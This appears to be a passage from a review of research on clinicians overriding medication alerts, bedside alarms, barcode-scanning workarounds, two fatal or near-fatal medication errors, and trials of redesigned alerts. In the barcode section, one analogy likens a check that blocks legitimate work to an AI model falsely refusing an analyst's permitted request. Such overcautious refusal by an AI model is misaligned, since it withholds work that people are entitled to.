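The record can often confirm the claim that a patient has tolerated a drug before. For interaction alerts, the researchers found that patients had taken both drugs long enough to support the claim in 63 of 78 cases. But even a true claim may not justify the override. Physicians and nurse practitioners gave this reason for 180 of their 250 kidney overrides, and Cho and colleagues judged only 32% of those 180 appropriate. A patient can take metformin, a diabetes drug, safely for years until the kidneys decline. The alert is about that decline, so the earlier years of safe use are weak evidence of the present risk. Overrides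 were still appropriate more often for renewals than for new prescriptions (36% compared with about 5%).

Many recorded override reasons contain no information. In the two hospitals Alsaidan and colleagues studied, the software required physicians to choose a reason from a menu after each override. In 43.3% of cases they chose "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, and in 37.7% they chose the option indicating no reason. Physicians typed an explanation in fewer than one case in 200, and about 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single letter or a repeated letter.

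Prescribers who leave the reason blank may still have one, though. In 80 of the interaction overrides, they selected "other" and wrote nothing, but the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had received both drugs before. Prescribers may see little point in typing an explanation that is already in the chart. A hospital that treats blank reasons as evidence of bad prescribing would therefore be wrong much of the time. It would also miss many patients who weren't being monitored if it took "will monitor" at face value.

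### A few rules, drugs and prescribers

Overrides are concentrated in a few rules and drugs. Alsaidan and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years, almost 80% of them for duplicate drugs. A physician ordering nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each additional strength as a duplicate. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts per medication. In the Boston practices, eight drugs accounted for about three quarters of the sampled interaction overrides, and the cholesterol drug simvastatin alone accounted for a fifth.

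High-dose alerts in intensive care followed a similar pattern. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, reviewed 1,418 overrides at a Boston hospital and judged 88.8% appropriate. Insulin infusions accounted for 262 of the overrides, all of them appropriate. Many of the alerts warned about continuous infusions that followed the hospital's own guidelines. For 89 of the 139 drugs involved, reviewers found no inappropriate overrides. But in 15 cases, prescribers overrode alerts that had caught apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero in a dose.

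A small share of prescribers also accounts for many of the overrides, at least for kidney alerts. Of the 584 prescribers who received these alerts, 40 received almost half of them. These 40 overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the rest overrode about 70%. In a chart review, Cho and colleagues judged 28.4% of overrides appropriate among the most frequent overriders and 31.6% in a comparison group who overrode less often. The frequent overriders made more bad decisions mainly because they received more alerts and overrode a larger share of them, so the review doesn't support blaming most bad overrides on a few careless people.

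Differences between prescribers accounted for only 11% of the overall variability in overrides in *Provider variation in responses to warnings* (2016), which covers 157,482 responses by 1,717 prescribers to six kinds of alert. Individual override rates varied widely around an average of 45.2%, but most of the overall variability must come from other sources, such as the alert, the patient or the circumstances of the order. A hospital could still do some good by talking to the 40 prescribers who received so many kidney alerts, but it would probably learn more by asking why their patients trigger so many.

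### Harm after an override

Few researchers have followed patients to see what happened after an override. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found clinical outcomes in only five.

The clearest evidence that inappropriate overrides are dangerous comes from intensive care. Poly and colleagues summarize a study by Wong's team that compared rates of adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medication, after appropriate and inappropriate overrides of five kinds of alert. Inappropriate overrides had 16.5 potential or definite events per 100, compared with 2.74 per 100 for appropriate ones. The rates were 30.8 and zero for kidney alerts, but much closer for dose alerts, at 17.6 and 11.1. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an average of 2.25 more days in intensive care.

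These results suggest that reviewers can tell risky overrides from safe ones. They don't prove that the overrides caused the injuries, because the sickest patients may receive the most questionable orders and also have the most complications. About five in six inappropriate overrides led to no event that reviewers could find, so an override can be inappropriate without being harmful.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues' study of high-dose alerts also reports a higher rate of events for inappropriate overrides (5.0 per 100) than for appropriate ones (1.3 per 100), but it can't show that inappropriate overrides were more dangerous. Both rates include only the cases in which the patient received the drug. There were ten events among 791 such appropriate overrides and one among 20 inappropriate ones, in a patient with kidney injury who became confused on an antibiotic. If both kinds of override were equally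 risky, chance alone would put at least one of the 11 events among the 20 inappropriate overrides about a quarter of the time. The article nevertheless reports a highly significant difference (*p* < 0.001).

Only 12.6% of the inappropriate orders reached a patient, compared with 62.9% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues think that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves may have noticed the mistakes later. Across all overrides, whether or not the patient received the drug, events were about equally rare after both kinds, at 0.6 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 0.8 per 100 appropriate ones. An override could do more harm in a clinic with fewer checks than in a hospital where other people check the order afterward.

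Small studies can also make overrides look safer than they are. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared a hospital's old software with the commercial product that replaced it. The new system produced far more alerts and overrides, but the researchers found no adverse events in 43 cases where prescribers had overridden a warning about drugs that should not be given together. Finding none in so few cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

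### Why the override rate measures neither danger nor fatigue

A hospital with a high override rate can still have few inappropriate overrides. The number of inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts is the percentage of alerts overridden multiplied by the share of overrides that are inappropriate.

The table does this for four of the studies above, with one figure adjusted. Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed similar numbers of most kinds of alert and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. But duplicate-drug alerts, which physicians were usually right to override, were much more common in practice than in the sample. Weighting each kind of alert by how often physicians overrode it raises the appropriate share to about 87%.

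| Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, primary care (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 60.2% | 68.2% | 19 |
| Kidney function, primary care (Cho and colleagues) | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55 |
| High doses, intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | 93.0% | 88.8% | 10 |
| All kinds, two Saudi hospitals (Alsaidan and colleagues) | 95.2% | about 87% | 13 |

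The two settings with the highest override rates had the fewest inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts. These are rough estimates, since each team used its own criteria and the two primary care samples came from prescribers who received many alerts. A hospital could also lower its rate per 100 alerts by adding pointless alerts for people to dismiss. The Saudi hospitals had 13 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, but they showed about 87 alerts for every 100 medications ordered. That is roughly 11 inappropriate overrides per 100 orders, which makes them look worse than the per-alert rate does.

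Even when most overrides are appropriate, physicians may still miss a large share of the relevant alerts. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers approved of 92.4% of physicians' responses, mostly because only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant and physicians rightly ignored nearly all the others. But physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, more than half. In another eight cases, they followed an alert that they should have ignored. Park and colleagues' reviewers agreed with one another less than those in most other studies, with kappas of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

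The override rate is also a poor measure of alert fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. They found one, in a review that used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Researchers have therefore spent years testing ways to reduce alert fatigue without agreed criteria for identifying it.

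Ray and colleagues would consider it a stronger sign of fatigue if override rates barely changed with the kind of alert, as in the Alabama allergy data. By contrast, clinicians in the intensive care study that Poly and colleagues summarize overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuited to older patients, so they were clearly paying attention to some alerts. The few overrides in older patients were the least defensible. Reviewers judged only 14.3% of them appropriate, compared with 87.5% of the kidney overrides.

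The right remedy depends on why prescribers override alerts. Prescribers who are worn out by irrelevant alerts need fewer of them. Ray and colleagues argue that if prescribers read the alerts but underestimate the danger of an interaction, stating its severity more clearly may work better, while narrower alert rules could remove warnings that patients need.

For future studies, they propose to measure fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences such as seasonal changes in workload. Under this definition, a prescriber is fatigued if they start to dismiss correct alerts, but not if they override more alerts because more of them are false. Nobody has yet tested the measure. Alsaidan and colleagues compared override rates across three calendar years and found mostly small differences, but to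 detect fatigue in this sense, a hospital would also have to repeat the chart review at intervals with the same criteria, because logs don't show whether a response was appropriate.

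## Ignored alarms and bypassed safety steps, from hospital observation and case reports

Researchers can use logs and chart reviews to count overrides and separate good ones from bad, but these records reveal little about why a competent person makes a bad one. To find out, researchers have recorded alarms at the bedside, followed nurses on their rounds and interviewed doctors. Investigators have also reconstructed a few serious accidents in detail.

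### Alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor raises an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm or vital signs cross a limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

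Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the stored tracings and judged 88.8% false. One patient, whose heart signal was too weak on most of the electrodes for the software to read properly, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, can kill if it lasts, but the monitor sounds an alarm after six beats. The reviewers confirmed 502 of 3,861 such alarms. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients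 who had them died. Excluding the 334 alarms from the patient with the implant, about one alarm in 290 called for treatment. Ignoring a real emergency is surely more than about 290 times as bad as a wasted trip to the bedside, so by the rule given earlier, a nurse should still answer every alarm.

Better settings would have prevented many of the alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour during that patient's six days in intensive care. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message. Only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on.

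Drew and colleagues did not study how nurses responded to the alarms. The evidence of harm comes mostly from incident reports. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, the body that accredits US hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. In one case, a man with a head injury had a racing heart and falling oxygen levels for about an hour before staff responded, and by then he had stopped breathing. Someone had wrongly turned an alarm off in 36 of the 98 events, and in 25 the alarm could not be heard everywhere it needed to be. The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but gives no figure for it.

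Most such reports are voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns against using them to estimate rates or trends. Totals from other sources differ widely. A US Food and Drug Administration database contains 566 reports of alarm-related deaths over five and a half years, while AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* cites a newspaper investigation that found more than 200 in five years. Neither total includes patients saved by alarms.

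It is also hard to establish that alarm fatigue caused a particular death. After a patient died in 2010, nurses did not recall hearing the low-heart-rate alarms, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But the nurses might have been out of earshot or busy with someone else. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but they have not established how strong the relationship is.

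### What doctors find tiring

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals about the alerts in their record and prescribing systems. The doctors dismissed many alerts after a glance at the title or color, which one compared to whack-a-mole, but they often didn't find this tiring. They were more likely to complain about alerts that took effort, for instance because the wording was unclear or because they had to cancel an order and look something up in another part of the record. Some read such alerts carefully at first but later began to dismiss them to save effort.

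Clinicians may therefore override an alert quickly because they are fatigued, because they want to avoid fatigue, or because they recognize a familiar warning, and the log entry is the same in all three cases.

The doctors objected to alerts that were irrelevant or repetitive, or that appeared several at once, but rarely to the number of alerts alone. They also paid less attention to an alert that went to the whole team, or one about a drug that someone else had told them to order. Some judged an alert's importance by how easily they could close it. "If it was so important, you couldn't click x, right?" one said. Another liked having to give a reason for overriding important alerts, because it forced doctors to skim the alerts. That works only if people take the question seriously, and in the Saudi hospitals described earlier, most of the typed reasons were nonsense.

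In the interviews, doctors described both overload and habit, the two explanations discussed earlier. One felt alert fatigue in waves, when tasks built up. Another said people pay attention again after a mistake, but go back to clicking automatically once nothing has gone wrong for a while. A third thought a new color or font would stop working once an alert had appeared 20 times in a day.

Newly qualified doctors also learned to click through alerts by watching their colleagues do it and hearing them complain about the alerts. A doctor could pick up this habit in the first week, so it isn't alert fatigue in the usual sense. Removing bad alerts might have little effect until senior doctors changed their behavior too.

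The interviews can identify possible causes, but not how common they are. Newton and colleagues recruited volunteers, some through professional contacts. Some participants reported seeing patients prescribed drugs they were allergic to and blamed alert fatigue, but the researchers did not check these accounts against patient records.

### Workarounds to barcode scanning

Barcode scanning is meant to catch errors at the last step, when a nurse gives the patient a drug. The nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the order. If they don't match, the computer warns the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the warning and record a reason. The nurse can also override the scan if the scanner can't read a barcode.

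Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this process at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. At two of the hospitals, they made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses. They also interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from four hospitals. The nurses knew researchers were watching, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual.

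The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Seven involved skipping a step, such as scanning the wristband or reading the label. In another, nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved unauthorized steps. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on a belt ring, a cart or a doorjamb and scanned those instead of the wristband. Some muted the scanner to avoid waking patients. Others left the computer in the hallway, where they couldn't see a warning that they were about to treat the wrong person.

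Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Wristbands got wet or chewed, batteries died, and carts didn't fit into patients' rooms. Sometimes the label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered it. If the pharmacy sent a tablet of the wrong strength, the scanner rejected it even though the nurse could make up the correct dose. Each cause contributed to several workarounds. Giving a drug without scanning it had 19 possible causes, so fixing only one of them probably wouldn't eliminate the practice.

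In the logged month, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 medications and 4.2% of about 142,000 patient identifications. These figures also include every drug recorded without a successful scan, so they don't measure how often nurses ignored a mismatch warning. For more than three quarters of the medication overrides, the only reason nurses gave was that the barcode would not scan. For 60% of the patient overrides, the wristband was missing or unreadable. In most of these cases, the check had failed without giving the nurse a warning to consider, and the patient still needed the drug.

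A torn barcode that won't scan is closer to a false refusal by an AI model than to an ordinary medication alert. A prescriber can read an alert and disagree with it, but the nurse has a legitimate task that can't pass the check, like an analyst whose malware request a filter blocks.

The logs also provided evidence for only three of the 15 types of workaround. The researchers found the rest by watching staff, talking to them or analyzing the process. A scan of a copied wristband looks like a proper scan in the log. If a hospital disciplined nurses for overrides without repairing the scanners and wristbands, its override rate might fall simply because more nurses carried copies.

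Scanning still seems to have prevented many mistakes. In a later year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently changed the drug or patient after 23,828 warnings, or about 2,000 a month. In the earlier month when overrides were logged, they overrode roughly 19 times that monthly number. Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or injuries, so the study can't show how much harm the workarounds did. Some may have helped patients, such as by getting them an urgent drug sooner.

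The researchers doubt that more rules would help and think that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it." One of the hospital systems replaced the batteries in all its machines, and changes to equipment and policy reduced several of the workarounds. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of qualitative studies, reports that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work still easily undermine the benefits of scanning.

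### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease received 38.5 antibiotic pills at UCSF instead of one. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine there, later interviewed the nurse involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

According to EyeWorld, an ophthalmology magazine, the error began when the order screen defaulted to milligrams per kilogram, the setting for children who weigh less than 40 kilograms. The intended dose was in plain milligrams, so the software multiplied it by the patient's weight. The size of the error implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms, just below the cutoff. EyeWorld attributes the order to a pharmacist, but AHRQ describes the person as a physician.

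A physician went ahead with an order despite a warning. The physician had dozens of other tasks waiting, and colleagues had advised them to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ. The medical news site MDedge reports that every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved then carried out the order exactly as written.

The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that a nurse had doubts about a patient's dose, but a barcode scan confirmed it. The patient swallowed all the pills and became anxious, confused and numb. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

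The physician did not act on a correct warning, and the nurse gave a patient half a cup of pills. Both were recognizable mistakes. When Wachter asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she said she had thought the patient was a good kid for taking them all, and then she began to cry.

The system's design made both mistakes easier. The default unit turned an ordinary number into a dangerous dose, and the software let the prescriber override a warning about a dose more than 38 times too high. The barcode scan compared the pills with the order, so it could detect the wrong drug or patient, but not a mistake in the order. Because the scan confirmed the dose, a suspicious nurse was probably less likely to call someone. After the first alert, the scan and the staff who trusted the order all relied on the same wrong number, so the hospital had fewer independent safeguards than it appeared to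 have.

The advice to ignore alerts is harder to classify because the physician chose to follow it, but it was also part of how the hospital worked. It resembles what the Australian doctors learned from their colleagues, and it may have been reasonable for most of the alerts that physicians saw.

Other hospitals have had similar accidents. AHRQ describes one in which the ordering software defaulted to three daily doses of phenytoin, a seizure drug, and the prescriber overrode the resulting dose warning. The hospital then changed the default to once a day, a fix that works even if nobody reads the alert. AHRQ also summarizes a study of antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts, in which many overdoses reached patients and caused symptoms. The investigators used the results to remove some useless alerts. These reports make it unlikely that the UCSF case was isolated, but they don't show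 how often ignoring a dose alert leads to this kind of harm.

### The death at Vanderbilt

On December 26, 2017, a patient waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked for something to calm her claustrophobia, and a physician ordered two milligrams of Versed, a sedative. According to the federal inspection report, reproduced in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, the order was in the system at 2:47 p.m., a pharmacist verified it at 2:49, and at 2:59 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, took vecuronium instead of Versed from an automated dispensing cabinet. Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

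According to a University of Florida case summary (2022), Vaught couldn't find Versed in the patient's profile because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function to search beyond the profile, typed "VE" and selected the first result. In radiology, she looked for a scanner to check the drug against the patient's wristband, but apparently didn't find one. A decade earlier, Koppel's team had found that nurses could not always scan in some places, including radiology.

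She then injected the drug and left without monitoring the patient, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *A Healthcare Workers Worst Fear* (2022). No physician had ordered vecuronium for the patient, and no pharmacist had checked it. The Tennessee television station WBIR reports that the patient's heart stopped during the scan and that she died after doctors took her off a breathing machine.

At Vaught's trial in 2022, prosecutors argued that she had made many mistakes and overlooked obvious warning signs. The jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had selected the wrong drug, failed to notice before injecting it, and left without watching the patient.

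The cabinet's design was also at fault. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that studies medication errors, writes in ECRI's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* that nurses could use an override to get a paralyzing drug after typing only two letters, and that they couldn't search for brand and generic names at the same time. According to KFF Health News, requiring a third letter would probably have prevented the mix-up, since that is where the two names start to differ. Federal investigators also faulted the hospital because nobody monitored the patient afterward.

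It is less clear whether nurses at Vanderbilt routinely used the override. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017, but that these ended weeks before the death. Nurses who got used to overriding the cabinets might well have continued afterward, since workarounds can become routine within weeks, but the testimony doesn't establish that they did. A count of the unit's overrides before and after the repair would be much better evidence.

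Overriding a dispensing cabinet can be more dangerous than overriding a medication alert. When a prescriber overrides an alert, the order stays in the system, where a pharmacist or nurse may still catch a mistake. At Vanderbilt, the override let the nurse take a drug that no physician had ordered, so the pharmacist had no order to check. Hospitals need quick access to drugs in an emergency, but the cabinet gave the same access for a routine sedative.

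Vaught's prosecution may also make such failures harder to find. ISMP warned in ECRI's *ISMP Calls for a System-Based Response to Errors, Not Criminal Prosecution* that criminal charges can discourage staff from reporting errors. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one. Much of what researchers know about barcode workarounds and the UCSF overdose comes from staff who described what they had done, and fewer will do so if they expect their accounts to be used as evidence against them.

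## Trials and before-and-after studies of redesigned alerts

When clinicians override important alerts, a hospital can make those alerts harder to override, or it can show fewer, more accurate alerts. Hospitals have tried both, but researchers have seldom tested the results well. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, lists 75 factors that may affect whether clinicians accept an alert by changing or cancelling the order. Only nine studies tested whether acceptance rose after a change to the alerts.

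### A nearly hard stop for warfarin

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians still prescribed them together. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe their team's randomized trial of a stronger measure. The team began the trial in August 2006 and published it in 2010. They assigned 985 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to an alert that blocked the order, and 986 to the usual phone call.

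Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection. Recording this reason required no outside help, so the alert was not quite a hard stop, but clinicians used this option for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. Clinicians with the alert reordered the drug on 43% of occasions, about half the control group's 86.5%.

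The ten-minute limit makes both rates uncertain. A clinician who reordered the drug after 11 minutes counted as having complied. In the Seoul emergency department described earlier, most of the apparent compliance disappeared when researchers looked at the next 48 hours. In the control group, the limit may have excluded orders that clinicians canceled after a later call from the pharmacist. Also, only 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, for 52 patients, so many alerts were repeats.

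Clinicians complied most often in the first three months and less often after that, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the effect was starting to wear off. Fatigue with this alert probably doesn't explain the decline, because about 94% of the clinicians in the group never triggered it and the rest did so an average of three or four times. Clinicians may have learned from colleagues how to get past it, or been tired of alerts in general.

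The team checked each month for harm caused by the alert and found four affected patients in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, missed preventive treatment with it. Two others had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and one by three days. The alert's instructions may have contributed to the warfarin delays, because they covered patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not patients who needed to start warfarin while staying on the antibiotic.

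According to Penn Medicine, the delays harmed none of the four patients. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work.

Four of the 52 patients, or about one in 13, had treatment delayed or missed, which is a high rate for a safety measure. The alert may still have done more good than harm, since bleeding on warfarin can be serious. We can't tell from this trial, because the researchers did not establish how many patients in each group bled.

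### Soft stops and passive notices

In the same month, the team began a second trial, of an alert about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a standard commercial alert that they could ignore or a customized alert that required a response.

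The customized alert, which was more demanding, did no better than the passive one. Clinicians responded as desired to 25% of the 464 customized alerts and 28% of the 560 passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16), a result compatible with a moderate reduction in the odds, no effect, or a doubling. The trial had no group without an alert, so it can't show whether either version was better than no alert.

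The two trials suggest that an interruption has little effect if the clinician can dismiss it, while a block has a large one. But the trials involved different drugs and control groups, and clinicians may have worried less about the painkillers.

Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarizes the findings. Most of the studies found improvements, for example in preventing clots in trauma patients and avoiding unnecessary scans for back pain. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Hard stops worked better in three of them, and one of these reported significant savings from preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, both kinds of alert helped equally. No study compared rates of adverse events, so the evidence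 that hard stops work better than soft ones is limited to what clinicians ordered.

Some clinicians found ways around the hard stops. Of the ten studies that covered users' experience, three reported poor acceptance. In one, a hospital added a hard stop to a note template so that doctors would record the purpose of chemotherapy. The doctors did not record it more often, and some reported avoiding the template. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the alert's threshold. In the third, a hard stop required a pain assessment, and many clinicians took the fastest route through the form even when this produced contradictory records. A hard stop on a form can therefore make records less accurate, because the software can require an entry but can't easily check whether it is true.

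The studies with better acceptance attributed it to involving users in the design, revising the alert several times and responding quickly to feedback. One added that its hard stops were rare.

### Ranking alerts by severity

If every warning looks the same, a busy clinician has to read each one to find out whether it matters, so many hospitals sort alerts into tiers, with a different display for each level of danger. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital had tiers, including hard stops for the most severe interactions, and the other displayed all alerts the same way. Together, the hospitals produced 71,350 alerts over a year.

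Clinicians complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% and 34%, but hard stops at the tiered hospital gave clinicians no way to refuse. Compliance with moderately severe alerts was also 29% and 10%, and this gap is more informative because hard stops can't account for it.

Tiers may not account for the difference between the two hospitals either, because the hospitals could have differed in other ways, such as their patients, software or staff habits. Paterno and colleagues had no before-and-after figures for a hospital that introduced tiers. The hospital without tiers also provides some evidence that clinicians read their alerts. They complied with severe warnings more than three times as often as with moderate ones, even though the display did not distinguish the two. They still overrode two thirds of the severe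 warnings.

Later studies are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes a before-and-after study in which prescribers were four times as likely to accept an interaction alert after a redesign. But in the same project, the hospital changed the alerts' tiers, display and targeting, as well as the period over which the software checked for interactions, so any of these changes might have produced the improvement.

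Tiers also depend on someone's judgment of what is severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus in the literature on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. One expert on its panel argued that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative, since there is less reason to accept the risk. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares the ratings in three databases and recommends a universal system for classifying severity. Until one exists, switching databases can move an interaction to another tier.

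### Showing fewer alerts

A simpler remedy is to turn off the less important alerts, in the hope that clinicians will pay more attention to the rest. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) tested this at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore. The hospital's medication safety committee had found that clinicians rarely accepted alerts, and in January 2014 the hospital stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity, leaving only the severe ones. The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

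The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% before the change to 16.0% afterward, while the share of those orders that clinicians erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. When an order triggered several alerts, the researchers couldn't tell which one had prompted the clinician to erase it, so they also analyzed orders with a single alert.

| Kind of alert | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
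|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose by 86% in relative terms, but clinicians still overrode 96 of every 100. The rise doesn't show that they paid more attention. The committee expected to remove about three quarters of the interaction alerts. If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have raised the average from 2.1% to 3.9% without any change in clinicians' behavior. The researchers acknowledge this problem, because they could not separate the two levels in the earlier data.

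The other alerts are a better test of attention because the hospital did not change them. Clinicians accepted the same share of duplicate alerts as before and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. This is evidence against the overload explanation of overrides, at least for a reduction of this size. If clinicians were acting from habit, they might need more than five months, or a more noticeable change, before they start reading the alerts again. The hospital announced the new policy by email, and the remaining alerts looked the same as before.

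The number of interaction alerts that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175. Some of the lost acceptances might have prevented injuries, and others might have changed treatment needlessly. Hospitals usually judge a set of alerts by its acceptance rate, which doesn't show this loss. A committee could push the rate close to 100% by keeping only the few alerts that almost everyone accepts.

*A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-Demand vs. Computer-Triggered Drug Decision* (2008) compared primary care doctors who had automatic alerts they could customize with doctors who ran a check when they wanted one. The automatic alerts reduced the odds of duplicate treatment by 45%. But the overall prevalence of prescribing problems did not differ between the groups, and the researchers concluded that neither approach reduced it.

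### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Some hospitals send an alert to a pharmacist, who contacts the prescriber if the warning seems justified. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on the design of medication alerts, excluding hard stops. Its main comparison used 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for a change in treatment. On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice delivered through pop-up windows and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways.

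Of the seven studies in the second group, four sent alerts to pharmacists, two used fax or mail, and one let prescribers start the check themselves. Hussain and colleagues concluded from a plot of the results that sending alerts to pharmacists was the only alternative that appeared to increase acceptance. Tiers, shortcuts for common corrections and compulsory override reasons showed no apparent benefit, which conflicts with Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals. Both findings are tentative because there were so few studies.

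Hussain and colleagues offer three explanations for the pharmacists' success. A colleague's advice may be more polite than a pop-up in red capital letters. Doctors are also used to asking pharmacists about drugs, so the advice fits how they already work. And pharmacists discard irrelevant warnings before they reach the doctor. This last explanation also weakens the comparison between pharmacists and pop-ups, because if pharmacists pass on only the best tenth of their alerts, doctors will accept more of their advice even if a pop-up with the same selection would have done equally well.

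Pharmacists who review overrides may find that few need a recommendation. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation for 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, or about one for every 40 overrides reviewed. This may be a good use of pharmacists' time if each accepted recommendation prevents a serious injury, but the study did not count injuries.

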